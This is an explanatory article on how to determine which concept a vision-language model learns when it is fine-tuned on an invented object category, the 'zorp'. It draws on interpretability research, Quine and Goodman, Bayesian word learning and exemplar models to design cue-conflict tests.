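# Testing what concept a fine-tuned vision-language model has learned from a made-up object category

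## Vision-language models, fine-tuning and made-up categories

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train it on very large collections of images and text, after which it can caption a photograph or answer a question about it. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can then fine-tune it by training it further on a small dataset of their own. Researchers who study how VLMs form concepts often teach them a category that exists only in the experiment, with an invented name such as "dax" or "zorp". If the model then labels the objects correctly, it has learned something that separates them from other objects, but many different concepts could lead to the same labels. Finding out which one it has learned requires tests of its behaviour and its internal workings.

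### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, a design that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes as the prevalent one. The encoder typically cuts the picture into a grid of patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. The connector is a small network, sometimes a single layer, that converts each of these vectors to the width the language model works with. The language model receives the converted vectors, known as visual tokens, in one row with the vectors for the words of the question, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. For an image $I$,

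$$v = f_{\text{enc}}(I), \qquad x_{\text{vis}} = g(v), \qquad \text{input to the language model} = [x_{\text{vis}};\, x_{\text{text}}],$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder and $g$ the connector. Each layer of the language model then adds an update to the vector at each position, and a mechanism called attention lets the positions that hold the question draw on the positions that hold the image. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

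A language model trained on text alone can evidently take in visual information without further training, once a connector translates it into the right form. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined each of three language models to each of three vision encoders and trained only the connector. An automated judge gave the nine resulting VLMs' captions an average score of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a fully trained commercial-grade model.

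All the visual information used in an answer passes through the encoder. If two objects produce the same encoder output, training the connector or the language model cannot enable the model to distinguish them. Even if the encoder outputs differ, the difference may never affect the answer.

### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuning example consists of an image, a question and the desired answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually

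$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, I,\, \text{question}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired answer. If the model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. Only the probability of the right answer enters the formula. Two models that reach 0.99 by way of different properties of the image have the same loss, which is the root of the whole difficulty.

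Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the tuned matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the rank $r$ is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16 the correction has 131,072. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins fine-tuning with exactly its old behaviour.

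LoRA often does as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two on language models and found that they performed equally on small and medium-sized training sets, the range that experiments with invented objects fall into. But it measured performance by loss, and models with equal loss can have learned different solutions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights, also in text-only models. LoRA introduced strong new directions into the weight matrices that were nearly unrelated to any direction in the original, and full fine-tuning almost never did. Changing only LoRA's scale and learning rate produced models with nearly identical accuracy on the training task but very different performance outside it.

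An experimenter also chooses which of the three parts to train and which to freeze, meaning their weights stay fixed. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared these choices on a VLM called LLaVA-OneVision. They taught it five skills in turn, including naming bird species and counting, and tracked its scores on eight unrelated benchmarks.

| Part trained | Gain on the skill being taught (points) | Change on unrelated benchmarks (points) |
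|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder only | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector only | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Language model only | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention weights of the language model only | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Most of the learning therefore took place in the language model. The encoder's share varies by model. Training the encoder and connector together gained 12.1 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.1 on LLaVA-NeXT. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) similarly reports that adding LoRA to the encoder brought no significant improvement over LoRA on the language model alone.

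Freezing the encoder can still matter. In *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, Boppana, Yun and colleagues trained a small encoder from scratch on coloured shapes, withholding certain shapes, colours and sizes until they fine-tuned the whole VLM. Letting the encoder train at that stage generally improved performance, though not to perfection. The language model stayed frozen throughout, so only the encoder and connector could adapt, and the encoder had not been trained on the withheld properties before then. An encoder trained on a large share of the internet's images is in a much better position. If it is frozen, the VLM has to build a newly taught category from visual distinctions it already made.

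Some effects of fine-tuning have little to do with vision. After Zhu and colleagues trained a model's feed-forward layers on counting, it began to caption ordinary pictures with sentences about how many photos they contained. The model still recognized what was in the pictures, but number words had become more likely everywhere. A model fine-tuned on zorps could likewise become more likely to say "zorp" whatever the picture shows, and an experimenter could mistake this for a broad concept.

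### Why the objects and the names are invented

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a VLM on pictures of zebras and then finds that it recognizes zebras in paintings, from behind and in black silhouette. She learns almost nothing about the effect of the fine-tuning, because the model could probably do all of this before. Developmental psychologists faced the same problem with children and addressed it by using unfamiliar objects. *The Novel Object and Unusual Name (NOUN) Database* (Horst and Hout, 2015) explains that novelty ensures a study tests learning from the experiment rather than prior knowledge.

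The name has to be new as well, because a familiar word already has a meaning. But a new word for a familiar object can become just a synonym. A model that learns to call chairs "blomwich" may have attached the word to its existing concept of a chair. It may also be less likely to use the word. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested five models with invented (nonce) words for 30 familiar things, 30 hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 wholly new objects. They put the names in the prompt, without fine-tuning. All five models used the new name least for the familiar things and most for the wholly new ones.

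An object chosen as new may be familiar to people, so its novelty needs checking. Horst and Hout showed photographs of 64 odd objects to 32 students. On average, 69% of the students said they had never seen a given object, and 47% agreed on what to call it, well below the 85% that earlier researchers had taken as the mark of a known object. A few objects failed the check because nearly everyone gave them the same name.

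Nobody can check a VLM's training data in this way, so experimenters control the images or names they use. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, photographed their own toy shapes, so no model could have trained on the pictures. Boppana and colleagues replaced the names of the withheld properties with strings of three random characters. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, used a program to draw random closed curves, then fine-tuned VLMs to learn arbitrary names for them. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, used an image generator to combine animal shapes with chosen textures and patterns, then inspected all 1,600 results by hand and kept the 1,103 that showed the intended combination.

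An invented object still has familiar properties. Students in Horst and Hout's study volunteered 1,426 remarks on the colour and texture of objects they could not name. A VLM, too, has learned "blue" and "striped" before the experiment begins. Because the category is invented, the model has no earlier link between its name and a set of properties, so any link found after fine-tuning must have formed during it. Further testing is needed to find out which properties that link involves.

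### Three things "it learned the concept" can mean

Saying that a model has learned a concept C, such as "three-lobed", may mean one of three things. The first is that the model answers yes for new images where C applies and no for those where it does not. The second is that the model's activations encode C, so that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, can pick out the images where C applies. The third is that the model's answers depend on the activations that encode C, so that changing those activations changes the answers.

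A model's answers can match a concept without depending on it, so a match is established only for the set of images tested. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested an off-the-shelf VLM on 197 pairs of images. Each pair had an ordinary image and a copy edited to change the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. The model answered correctly on 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 ordinary images it got right, it gave the same answer after the edit. Its answers followed the usual number for the animal, which is also the visible number in ordinary photographs, so a test on those alone would have suggested that the model counts legs, at least most of the time.

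Activations can also encode a concept that has no effect on the answer. The 2021 paper *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives a small example. A network takes three numbers $(i, j, k)$ and computes three intermediate values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. It outputs the second value and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input $(2, 3, 4)$, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe would recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first value, but changing that value from 5 to any other number would leave the output at 9.

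The same happens in trained networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image network with no language part, to count black rectangles with 100% accuracy. In its final layers, probes read the total count from the positions covering the objects with over 90% accuracy. Replacing the activations at those positions with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. The network did use the count, but by that depth it relied on a separate summary position, and the copies elsewhere no longer affected the answer.

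A VLM's encoder can capture a difference between images that its language model doesn't use when answering. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports on 83 images chosen because altering them had barely changed one model's answers. Across six VLMs, a probe on each model's own encoder distinguished altered from unaltered images 72 to 79% of the time, which was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which the answers changed. Because the images were selected for insensitivity, these figures don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the encoders held information about the alterations that rarely affected the answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a system merely represents from information that its later computations use. It notes that the same distinction applies to human brains, where object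 categories can be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorize.

### The zorp

Now suppose an experimenter invents a category, the zorp, and builds images that vary in four cues, each with two values.

| Digit | Cue | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shape | three-lobed | square |
| Second | Colour | blue | red |
| Third | Texture | striped | plain |
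| Fourth | Background | wood | grass |

Four digits describe each image. For example, 1111 is a blue, striped, three-lobed object on wood, and 1000 is a red, plain, three-lobed object on grass. Every zorp in the training set is 1111 and every non-zorp is 0000. The experimenter randomly varies position, size and angle in both groups, as Boppana and colleagues did with position and angle, so that none of them predicts the label. She fine-tunes a VLM to answer "Is this a zorp?" with "yes" or "no", then tests it on new images of the same two kinds, and it classifies all of them correctly.

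The model's answers perfectly match "three-lobed", "blue", "striped", "on wood" and any combination of the four. Ogata and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by choosing non-members that share some properties with the member, so none of the shared properties can define the category on its own. A 0000 image shares none of the four cues with a 1111 image, so it can't rule out any of these definitions.

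Probing the activations would not show which concept the model has learned either. An encoder trained on millions of photographs very probably distinguished red from blue before fine-tuning, so finding colour in the fine-tuned model's activations is not evidence that the model associates colour with the word "zorp". A model whose answers depend on shape may also depend on colour, in which case it could answer "no" to 1000 even though the object is three-lobed.

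The four cues allow sixteen combinations, and training covered two. The model's answers on the other fourteen depend on what it learned, and its 100% accuracy is compatible with any pattern of answers there.

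## Why labelled examples fit many descriptions, and what the candidates are

Each of the sixteen kinds of zorp image can be labelled "yes" or "no", so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to label them all. Training leaves fourteen of the labels open, so $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ labellings fit the training set perfectly. A few match short descriptions such as "three-lobed" or "blue", but most match nothing anyone would think of. For example, a labelling that counts only 1111, 1000, 0110 and 0011 as zorps fits as well as "three-lobed" does.

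More training images of the same two kinds would not reduce the number of labellings that fit the data. All 16,384 would still fit after a thousand new photographs of 1111, but one labelled photograph of 1100 would rule out half of them.

### What the training loss leaves open

Models that have learned different descriptions can have the same loss, because the loss depends only on their outputs for the training images. Their answers to new images therefore also depend on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Allen and colleagues built their tasks around this ambiguity. In one task, a VLM sees three objects of the same shape and colour under one invented name, so the name could refer to the shape, the colour or the combination of the two.

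Some training recipes add a penalty for large weights to the loss. This penalty is an inductive bias towards small weights, but it adds no information about unseen images either.

A learner with no bias could not generalise from the training examples. If it treated all 16,384 labellings as equally likely, it would give every unseen combination a 50% chance of being a zorp, because each one is a zorp in exactly 8,192 of them. This includes 1110, which differs from the training zorps only in its background.

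A very small classifier shows how a bias can arise. It codes each of four cues as +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The weights start at zero. Training uses equal numbers of 1111 and 0000 images and gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the four cues always agree in training, their weights get identical updates and stay equal. The trained classifier therefore follows the majority of cues. It answers "yes" to 1110 and "no" to 1000, but for 1100 the sum is zero, which favours neither answer.

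Now give colour twice the strength, so that it enters as +2 or −2. Its weight grows twice as fast as the others and multiplies an input twice as large. If $m_i$ is the strength of cue $i$ and $e_i$ is +1 or −1 according to its value in a new image, the total is proportional to

$$\sum_i m_i^2\, e_i ,$$

so colour counts four times as much as any other cue and outweighs the other three together. This classifier answers "yes" to everything blue and "no" to everything red, even to 1011, which has the zorp's shape, texture and background. Both classifiers label the training set perfectly. A VLM has billions of weights and a long history of earlier training, so nobody can predict its answers from this sum. But the example does show that how strongly a model already represents a cue can settle which concept it learns.

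The form of the training data also matters. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained a small text-only model from scratch on simple stories mixed with two made-up facts, that "valins" are poor and that "pezzdens" are fast. Some versions of the text repeated a fact word for word. Others conveyed it through individual cases, exceptions, or circumstances that strengthened or weakened it. Word-for-word repetition made the model worse at adjusting the fact to its context, while a varied mixture made it better. A person makes this kind of adjustment when they expect less speed from an airplane with broken engines. The experiment tested the properties of named groups in text and does not show that pictures have the same effect, but it gives a reason to expect that two training sets for the same category could leave a model with different concepts.

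### Gavagai and grue

Quine (1960) described this problem in *Word and Object*. He imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated, whose speakers say "Gavagai" when a rabbit is present. The linguist can try the word in different situations and note whether a speaker assents or dissents. Quine used the term "stimulus meaning" for all the situations that would prompt assent, together with all those that would prompt dissent.

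Quine claimed that even a complete stimulus meaning would not fix what "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to undetached parts of rabbits, to the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or to the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever a rabbit is there to see, so are all the others. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but he would first need to know which of the speaker's words means "same". By also translating that word differently, he could keep any of the interpretations consistent with what the speakers say.

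Quine's alternatives are harder to separate than the candidate descriptions of a zorp. A red three-lobed object fits "three-lobed" but not "blue", so showing it to the model can separate those two. No photograph could separate "zorp" from "momentary stage of a zorp", because a photograph shows only a moment. An experimenter who wants to know which images the model will call zorps can ignore that difference. Philosophers also disagree about whether Quine was right that nothing could separate his alternatives. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes counterexamples from Evans and Fodor and repairs that others have suggested.

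One of Quine's lesser-known examples is closer to the zorp. An American five-cent coin once had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" were true of the same coins. Suppose someone makes a coin with the usual head and a different back. A novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert would conclude that the coin is a fake. The two had agreed about every coin they had seen before, yet Quine held that the phrases already differed in stimulus meaning for the novice, because the novice was already disposed to react this way, even if nobody ever made such a coin.

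The altered coin plays the same role as a cue-conflict image, a test image in which cues that always appeared together in training point to different labels. For example, image 1100 has the shape and colour of a zorp but the texture and background of a non-zorp. A fine-tuned model is likewise disposed to answer "yes" or "no" to 1100 before anyone shows it the image.

Nelson Goodman raised a different difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time $t$ if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue, so nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined before $t$ is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations disagree about the colour of emeralds not examined before $t$.

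Whether a word needs a complicated definition that mentions a time depends on which words a speaker learned first, so "grue" can't be rejected for having one. Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", which applies to things examined before $t$ if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was that people may trust the predicates with a long record of use in earlier predictions.

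Which description of a zorp is simplest also depends on the learner's basic cues. Suppose those cues are shape and "matched", where an object is matched if it is three-lobed and blue or square and red. For this learner, "blue" is the more complicated concept, because it has to be defined as "three-lobed and matched, or square and unmatched". We therefore can't predict what a model will learn by assuming it will learn the simplest description unless we also specify what is simple for that model. That presumably depends on which properties its earlier training made easy to use.

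### What a finite set of answers can decide

No finite number of tests can narrow the possible concepts down to one. Suppose the experimenter tests all fourteen remaining combinations and the model's answers all match "three-lobed". Images can still vary in endless other ways, and the model might answer differently for green objects, pencil drawings or shapes with five lobes. However many of these variations she tests, infinitely many concepts will fit all the results but differ on untested images.

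An experimenter can use a test to choose among the candidates on a stated, finite list if every two of them differ on at least one image the experimenter can make. The objection still holds for the set of all possible concepts. Quine's linguist works this way. He hears "Gavagai" once near a rabbit, tries the word in a couple of situations chosen to rule out "White" and "Animal", then settles on "Rabbit" and stays ready to change his mind.

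A list of candidates for the zorp could contain every description that requires one or more of its four properties together, such as "three-lobed and striped", and every description that accepts any one from a set of them, such as "three-lobed or striped". There are 15 of each sort, and the 4 single properties belong to both, which leaves 26 different descriptions. Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns, so the experimenter needs at least five to pick out one of the 26. Without the list, the experimenter needs all fourteen answers to pick out one of the 16,384 labellings. Both counts assume that the model answers consistently.

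If the model's answers match none of the candidates, the experimenter's list was incomplete. If they match exactly one, she has ruled out the rest of the list but not every concept she left off it. For instance, "three-lobed" and "not square" agree on all sixteen kinds of image, because the only shapes in zorp images are three-lobed and square, but they would disagree on a star.

The list also has to suit the learner. According to Quine, a linguist who concludes that a gavagai is a whole rabbit assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. That assumption is reasonable for people but much less safe for a neural network, so a list for a VLM should include descriptions that no person would naturally consider.

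### When the choice of examples is evidence

People do narrow down a word's meaning from very few examples, even without counterexamples. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) offers an explanation. Suppose a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word might mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". The next three feps the child sees are also Dalmatians. Both meanings still fit, but if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that four randomly chosen feps were all Dalmatians.

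In their model the learner gives each hypothesis $h$ about the word a prior probability $p(h)$, its plausibility before any examples. After seeing $n$ examples $X$ that all fall under $h$, the learner computes

$$p(h \mid X) \;\propto\; p(h)\left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n},$$

where size is the number of things to which the hypothesis applies. A hypothesis that fails to cover one of the examples gets zero. Xu and Tenenbaum called this the size principle: among the hypotheses that fit, smaller ones gain, and they gain exponentially as examples accumulate.

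"1111 only" covers 1 kind of image and "three-lobed" covers 8. If the two have equal priors, three examples of 1111 favour "1111 only" by $8^3$ to 1, or 512 to 1. One example would favour it by only 8 to 1.

A learner that follows this principle still needs an inductive bias. Xu and Tenenbaum pointed out that a learner with equal priors for all possible sets of objects would always conclude that a word applies only to the examples it had already seen. To generalize usefully, the learner needs a prior that concentrates on relatively few hypotheses.

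What the examples show about a category also depends on how somebody picked them. The factor $1/\text{size}(h)$ is the chance of picking a particular object at random from the category. It assumes what researchers call strong sampling, in which somebody deliberately generates the examples as members of the category. In weak sampling, somebody chooses objects without regard to the category and labels them afterwards. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) develops a model that allows for mixtures of the two.

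Under weak sampling, a hypothesis gets a likelihood of 1 if it fits the labels and 0 if it does not, whatever its size, so the 512 to 1 advantage disappears. Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take into account how the examples were chosen. In one condition, the experimenter pointed out three similar-looking objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she pointed out one, then offered children a sticker for finding two more. They picked similar-looking objects, and she confirmed that these were feps. The labelled examples were essentially the same in both conditions, but in the second, a learner who did not know the word had chosen most of them. Adults and preschool children applied the word only to the narrow group when the experimenter chose the examples, and extended it to a broader group when the learner chose.

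Other evidence suggests that people follow the size principle only loosely. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when told explicitly that the sampling was strong, but even then not consistently.

A VLM that learns to answer "Is this a zorp?" need not favour the narrower meaning. Its loss depends on the probability of the answer given the image, not on the probability of the image. The loss therefore does not penalise "three-lobed" for the coincidence of seeing only 1111, and it treats "1111 only" and "three-lobed" as weak sampling does. Earlier training might still have given the model a preference for narrow meanings, but this would be part of its inductive bias and would need separate evidence.

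Even a learner that took account of how the images were chosen would reach a different result with two classes. Suppose someone randomly picks three zorps from the category and three non-zorps from everything outside it. "1111 only" has 1 kind of image inside the category and 15 outside, so it gives this training set a likelihood of $1^{-3} \times 15^{-3}$. "Three-lobed" has 8 inside and 8 outside, so it gives a likelihood of $8^{-3} \times 8^{-3}$. The likelihood ratio in favour of "1111 only" is now about 78 to 1 instead of 512 to 1. "Everything except 0000", which has 15 kinds inside and 1 outside, has the same likelihood as "1111 only", so the evidence favours a narrow concept of non-zorps as much as a narrow concept of zorps. These two concepts give opposite answers for all fourteen unseen combinations.

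Human learners also treat the two situations differently. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) compared people who saw examples of one category with people who saw examples of two, keeping the stimuli and responses the same. More examples of a category made people stricter about what else belonged to it when they saw only that category, but more willing to place new items in it when they also saw a second. Telling participants how the examples had been chosen altered these effects. Fine-tuning on zorps and non-zorps resembles the two-category task, so an experimenter should not expect extra zorps to narrow the model's concept.

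### The candidate descriptions

The table below defines eight descriptions that a model might learn from the zorp training set and shows how each classifies 1100, the blue three-lobed object with a plain surface, pictured on grass.

| Candidate | What the model would have learned | Answer for 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cue | One property decides | Yes for shape or colour, no for texture or background |
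| Shortcut | A property that predicts the label in training but is not part of the category the experimenter intended, such as "on wood" | No, if the shortcut is the background |
| Conjunction | Several properties, all necessary | Yes for "three-lobed and blue", no for any conjunction that includes texture or background |
| Disjunction | Several properties, any one sufficient | No for "striped or on wood", yes for any disjunction that includes shape or colour |
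| Prototype | Closeness to an average zorp, compared with closeness to an average non-zorp | Undecided if all cues count equally, otherwise the heavier pair of cues decides |
| Stored exemplars | Total similarity to the training zorps, compared with total similarity to the training non-zorps | The same as for the prototype |
| Nearest familiar concept | "Zorp" as another name for something the model already knew, such as a clover leaf | Yes, if a blue clover leaf is still a clover leaf to the model |
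| Not the other class | What non-zorps are like, with "zorp" for everything else | Yes, if non-zorps must be red, plain, square and on grass |

Of the 26 single cues, conjunctions and disjunctions, 13 give "yes" for 1100 and 13 give "no", so the answer for 1100 rules out half of them but doesn't show which of the remaining 13 is right.

All eight candidates are about how an image looks. A model might also learn something about what kind of thing the object really is, or about how a particular person would label it.

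Some candidates give the same answers on all sixteen kinds of image. A model that answers "yes" whenever at least $k$ of the four cues match the zorp behaves like a prototype learner with a threshold. At $k = 4$ it gives the same answers as the conjunction of all four properties, and at $k = 1$ the same answers as their disjunction. The weighted classifier described earlier also behaved like a single-cue learner once colour was strong enough. In such cases, tests on these images can establish which answers the model gives but not how it arrives at them.

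Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the experimenter's intention, so examining the model alone cannot establish it. The cue "on wood" is a shortcut if she meant "three-lobed object", but it is arguably part of the concept if she meant "ornament that people keep on wooden tables". Quine described a similar uncertainty. Suppose a certain fly is usually found near rabbits, and local people who glimpse an animal in the grass say "Gavagai" because they have spotted the fly. They may be using the fly only as evidence that the word applies, or the fly may have become part of the word's meaning. Quine held that there was no evident way to tell which. Similarly, a model might treat wood as a sign that an object is probably three-lobed, or as what makes it a zorp.

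A model that learned "zorp" as a synonym for "clover" might accept a green clover in a meadow, with a plain surface and no visible wood. Tür and colleagues found that models, especially GPT-4o Mini, tended not to rename familiar things, but in their tests the new names appeared only in a prompt. Fine-tuning on "zorp" rewards the new name directly and could overcome that tendency.

"Not the other class" is easy to overlook because the question asks about zorps. With two classes, a model can get every training answer right by learning only what the non-zorps have in common. A model that learned "square" and calls everything else a zorp will give the same answers as one that learned "three-lobed" on all sixteen kinds of image. It will also call a star, a shoe or an empty table a zorp, which the three-lobed learner would not.

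### Prototypes and stored exemplars

Psychologists have long debated whether people store a summary of a category or the individual cases. On the prototype account, a learner keeps an average member and compares new items with it. On the exemplar account, the learner keeps the individual cases and adds up their similarities to the new item. The exemplar account can describe a fine-tuned network's answers even if the network keeps no copies of its training images.

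Hendrickson and colleagues set out the best-known exemplar model, Nosofsky's generalized context model. The similarity between a new item $y$ and a stored item $x$ falls exponentially with the distance $d$ between them. Summing over the stored members of a category $c$ gives a response strength, and the probability of choosing $c$ is its share of the total:

$$s(x,y) = e^{-\lambda d(x,y)}, \qquad \eta(y,c) = \sum_{x \in c} s(x,y), \qquad P(c \mid y) = \frac{\eta(y,c)}{\sum_{c'} \eta(y,c')}.$$

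$\lambda$ sets how steeply similarity falls as distance grows. If distance is the number of cues on which two images differ, each mismatch multiplies similarity by $s = e^{-\lambda}$, a number between 0 and 1. An image that differs from a stored one only in colour then has similarity $s$ to it, and an image that differs in two cues has similarity $s^2$.

With the zorp's training set, the prototype and exemplar accounts make the same predictions. All the zorps are 1111, so their average is 1111 as well. The same is true of 0000. With equal numbers of images in each class, an image that shares $k$ cues with the zorps gets a "yes" probability of

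$$\frac{s^{4-k}}{s^{4-k}+s^{k}},$$

whether the learner stored one average or a thousand cases. For 1100, where $k = 2$, this is one half.

The two accounts make different predictions when members of a category differ from one another. Suppose the training zorps are 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, each missing one property, and the model has never seen 1111. Each property appears in three quarters of the training zorps, so 1111 is closer to their average than any of the four is. A prototype learner should therefore rate 1111 as a better zorp than any of the training items.

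An exemplar learner may not. The image 1111 differs from each of the four stored zorps in one cue, so its summed similarity is $4s$. The training item 1110 is identical to one stored zorp and differs from each of the other three in two cues, so its sum is $1 + 3s^2$. The training item has the higher sum when

$$1 + 3s^2 > 4s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (1-3s)(1-s) > 0,$$

which for $s$ below 1 means $s < \tfrac{1}{3}$. At $s = 0.2$, the sums are 0.8 for 1111 and 1.12 for 1110. At $s = 0.5$ they are 2 and 1.75, and the order is the same as for the prototype.

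This comparison counts only the zorps. A model that answers "yes" or "no" also learns about non-zorps, and they can remove the difference. Let the non-zorps be the mirror image, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The unseen 1111 differs from each of them in three cues, for a sum of $4s^3$. The trained 1110 differs from one in all four cues and from the others in two, for a sum of $3s^2 + s^4$. The ratio rule then gives

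$$P(\text{zorp} \mid 1111) = \frac{1}{1+s^2}, \qquad P(\text{zorp} \mid 1110) = \frac{1+3s^2}{1+6s^2+s^4}.$$

The probability for 1111 is higher than for 1110 at every $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s = 0.2$, it is about 96% for 1111 and 90% for 1110. The training item, 1110, is more similar to the stored zorps than 1111 is, but it is also much more similar to the stored non-zorps. So even if the fine-tuned model were more confident about 1111 than about its own training images, that would not show that it had formed a prototype.

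Other categories distinguish the accounts more clearly. Suppose texture and background are constant, and a zorp is anything that is either three-lobed or blue, but not both. Half the zorps are then three-lobed and half are blue, and the same is true of the non-zorps. The two classes therefore have the same average, so a learner with one prototype per class cannot tell them apart. An exemplar learner can, because each zorp has a summed similarity of $1+s^2$ to the stored zorps and $2s$ to the stored non-zorps. The first sum is larger by $(1-s)^2$, so the learner classifies every training image correctly.

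*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) uses a related design to distinguish reliance on exemplars from reliance on a rule about a single cue. Suppose a learner is trained that a red square is a dax, while a blue square and a blue circle are not, and is then tested on a red circle. A rule learner calls the red circle a dax, as people typically do, because colour separates the classes and squares occur in both. An exemplar learner has no clear preference, since the red circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the blue circle. Without the blue circle in training, both learners would call the red circle a dax, so the test would not distinguish them.

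The number of training images in each category also matters. If the experimenter uses twelve zorps and four non-zorps, all of the original two kinds, the exemplar model's probability of "yes" for 1100 rises from one half to three quarters, because each zorp adds the same similarity as each non-zorp. A model that only compares the picture with the two category averages would stay at one half. Seeing this rise in the fine-tuned model would still not show that it stores exemplars, since Hendrickson and colleagues note that many other models of categorization also favour the larger category. Fine-tuning on a majority of zorps could also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any picture.

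## Designing categories and test images that tell the candidates apart

Whether an experiment can separate these candidates depends on its images. The experimenter has to plan the training images especially carefully, because after fine-tuning she can add test images but can't change the images the model was trained on.

### Checking that the object is new

The experimenter first shows the untuned model fifty photographs of zorps and asks it to name the object in each. If forty of the answers are "clover", fine-tuning may only give the model a second word for clover. If the answers vary among "toy", "soap" and "ornament", the object has no settled name for this model, just as Horst and Hout's odd objects had none for most of their students.

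A vague answer such as "a plastic toy" can hide a close resemblance, so she also compares the vectors that the encoder computes for different images. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Tür and colleagues searched for look-alikes with CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. For each of their objects they picked the four most similar of 20,000 captioned images and used them as distractors. The same search would tell the experimenter which known things lie closest to a zorp.

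No fixed similarity score marks an object as new, but a sensible yardstick is the similarity between two photographs of the same kind of familiar object. If the encoder places zorps as close to clover leaves as clover leaves are to one another, it barely distinguishes them. She should measure this with the encoder of the VLM she is going to fine-tune, since another encoder may group the same objects differently. The look-alikes she finds are also useful as test images, because a fine-tuned model that calls a real clover leaf a zorp may have learned "zorp" as a synonym for "clover leaf".

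She also needs to know whether the model can detect the cues. Suppose the untuned model distinguishes blue from red in 99% of the pictures but striped from plain in only 60%. If the fine-tuned model's answers then don't depend on texture, the stripes may have been too faint. She can make them bolder until the model recognizes all four cues about equally well. Before any training, she also asks the model "Is this a zorp?" about all sixteen kinds of image and keeps the answers for comparison.

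### Crossing the cues

A factorial design includes every combination of cue values. For the zorp, the experimenter makes many pictures of each of the sixteen combinations, trains the model on two combinations and tests it on all sixteen.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built this design for image classifiers with no language part. They called the training set "diagonal", because if you lay out colours as rows and shapes as columns, the combinations in which both cues point to the same class lie on the diagonal. The test images come from the whole grid. With $K$ cues of $L$ values each, they scored a model $f$ once for every cue $k$:

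$$S_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c} P\big(f(c) = c_k\big),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations $c$ of cue values, $f(c)$ is the model's answer to an image with that combination, and $c_k$ is the class that cue $k$ points to. The score is the model's accuracy if cue $k$ alone decided the right answer. A model that follows shape perfectly scores 1 for shape and $1/L$ for every other cue.

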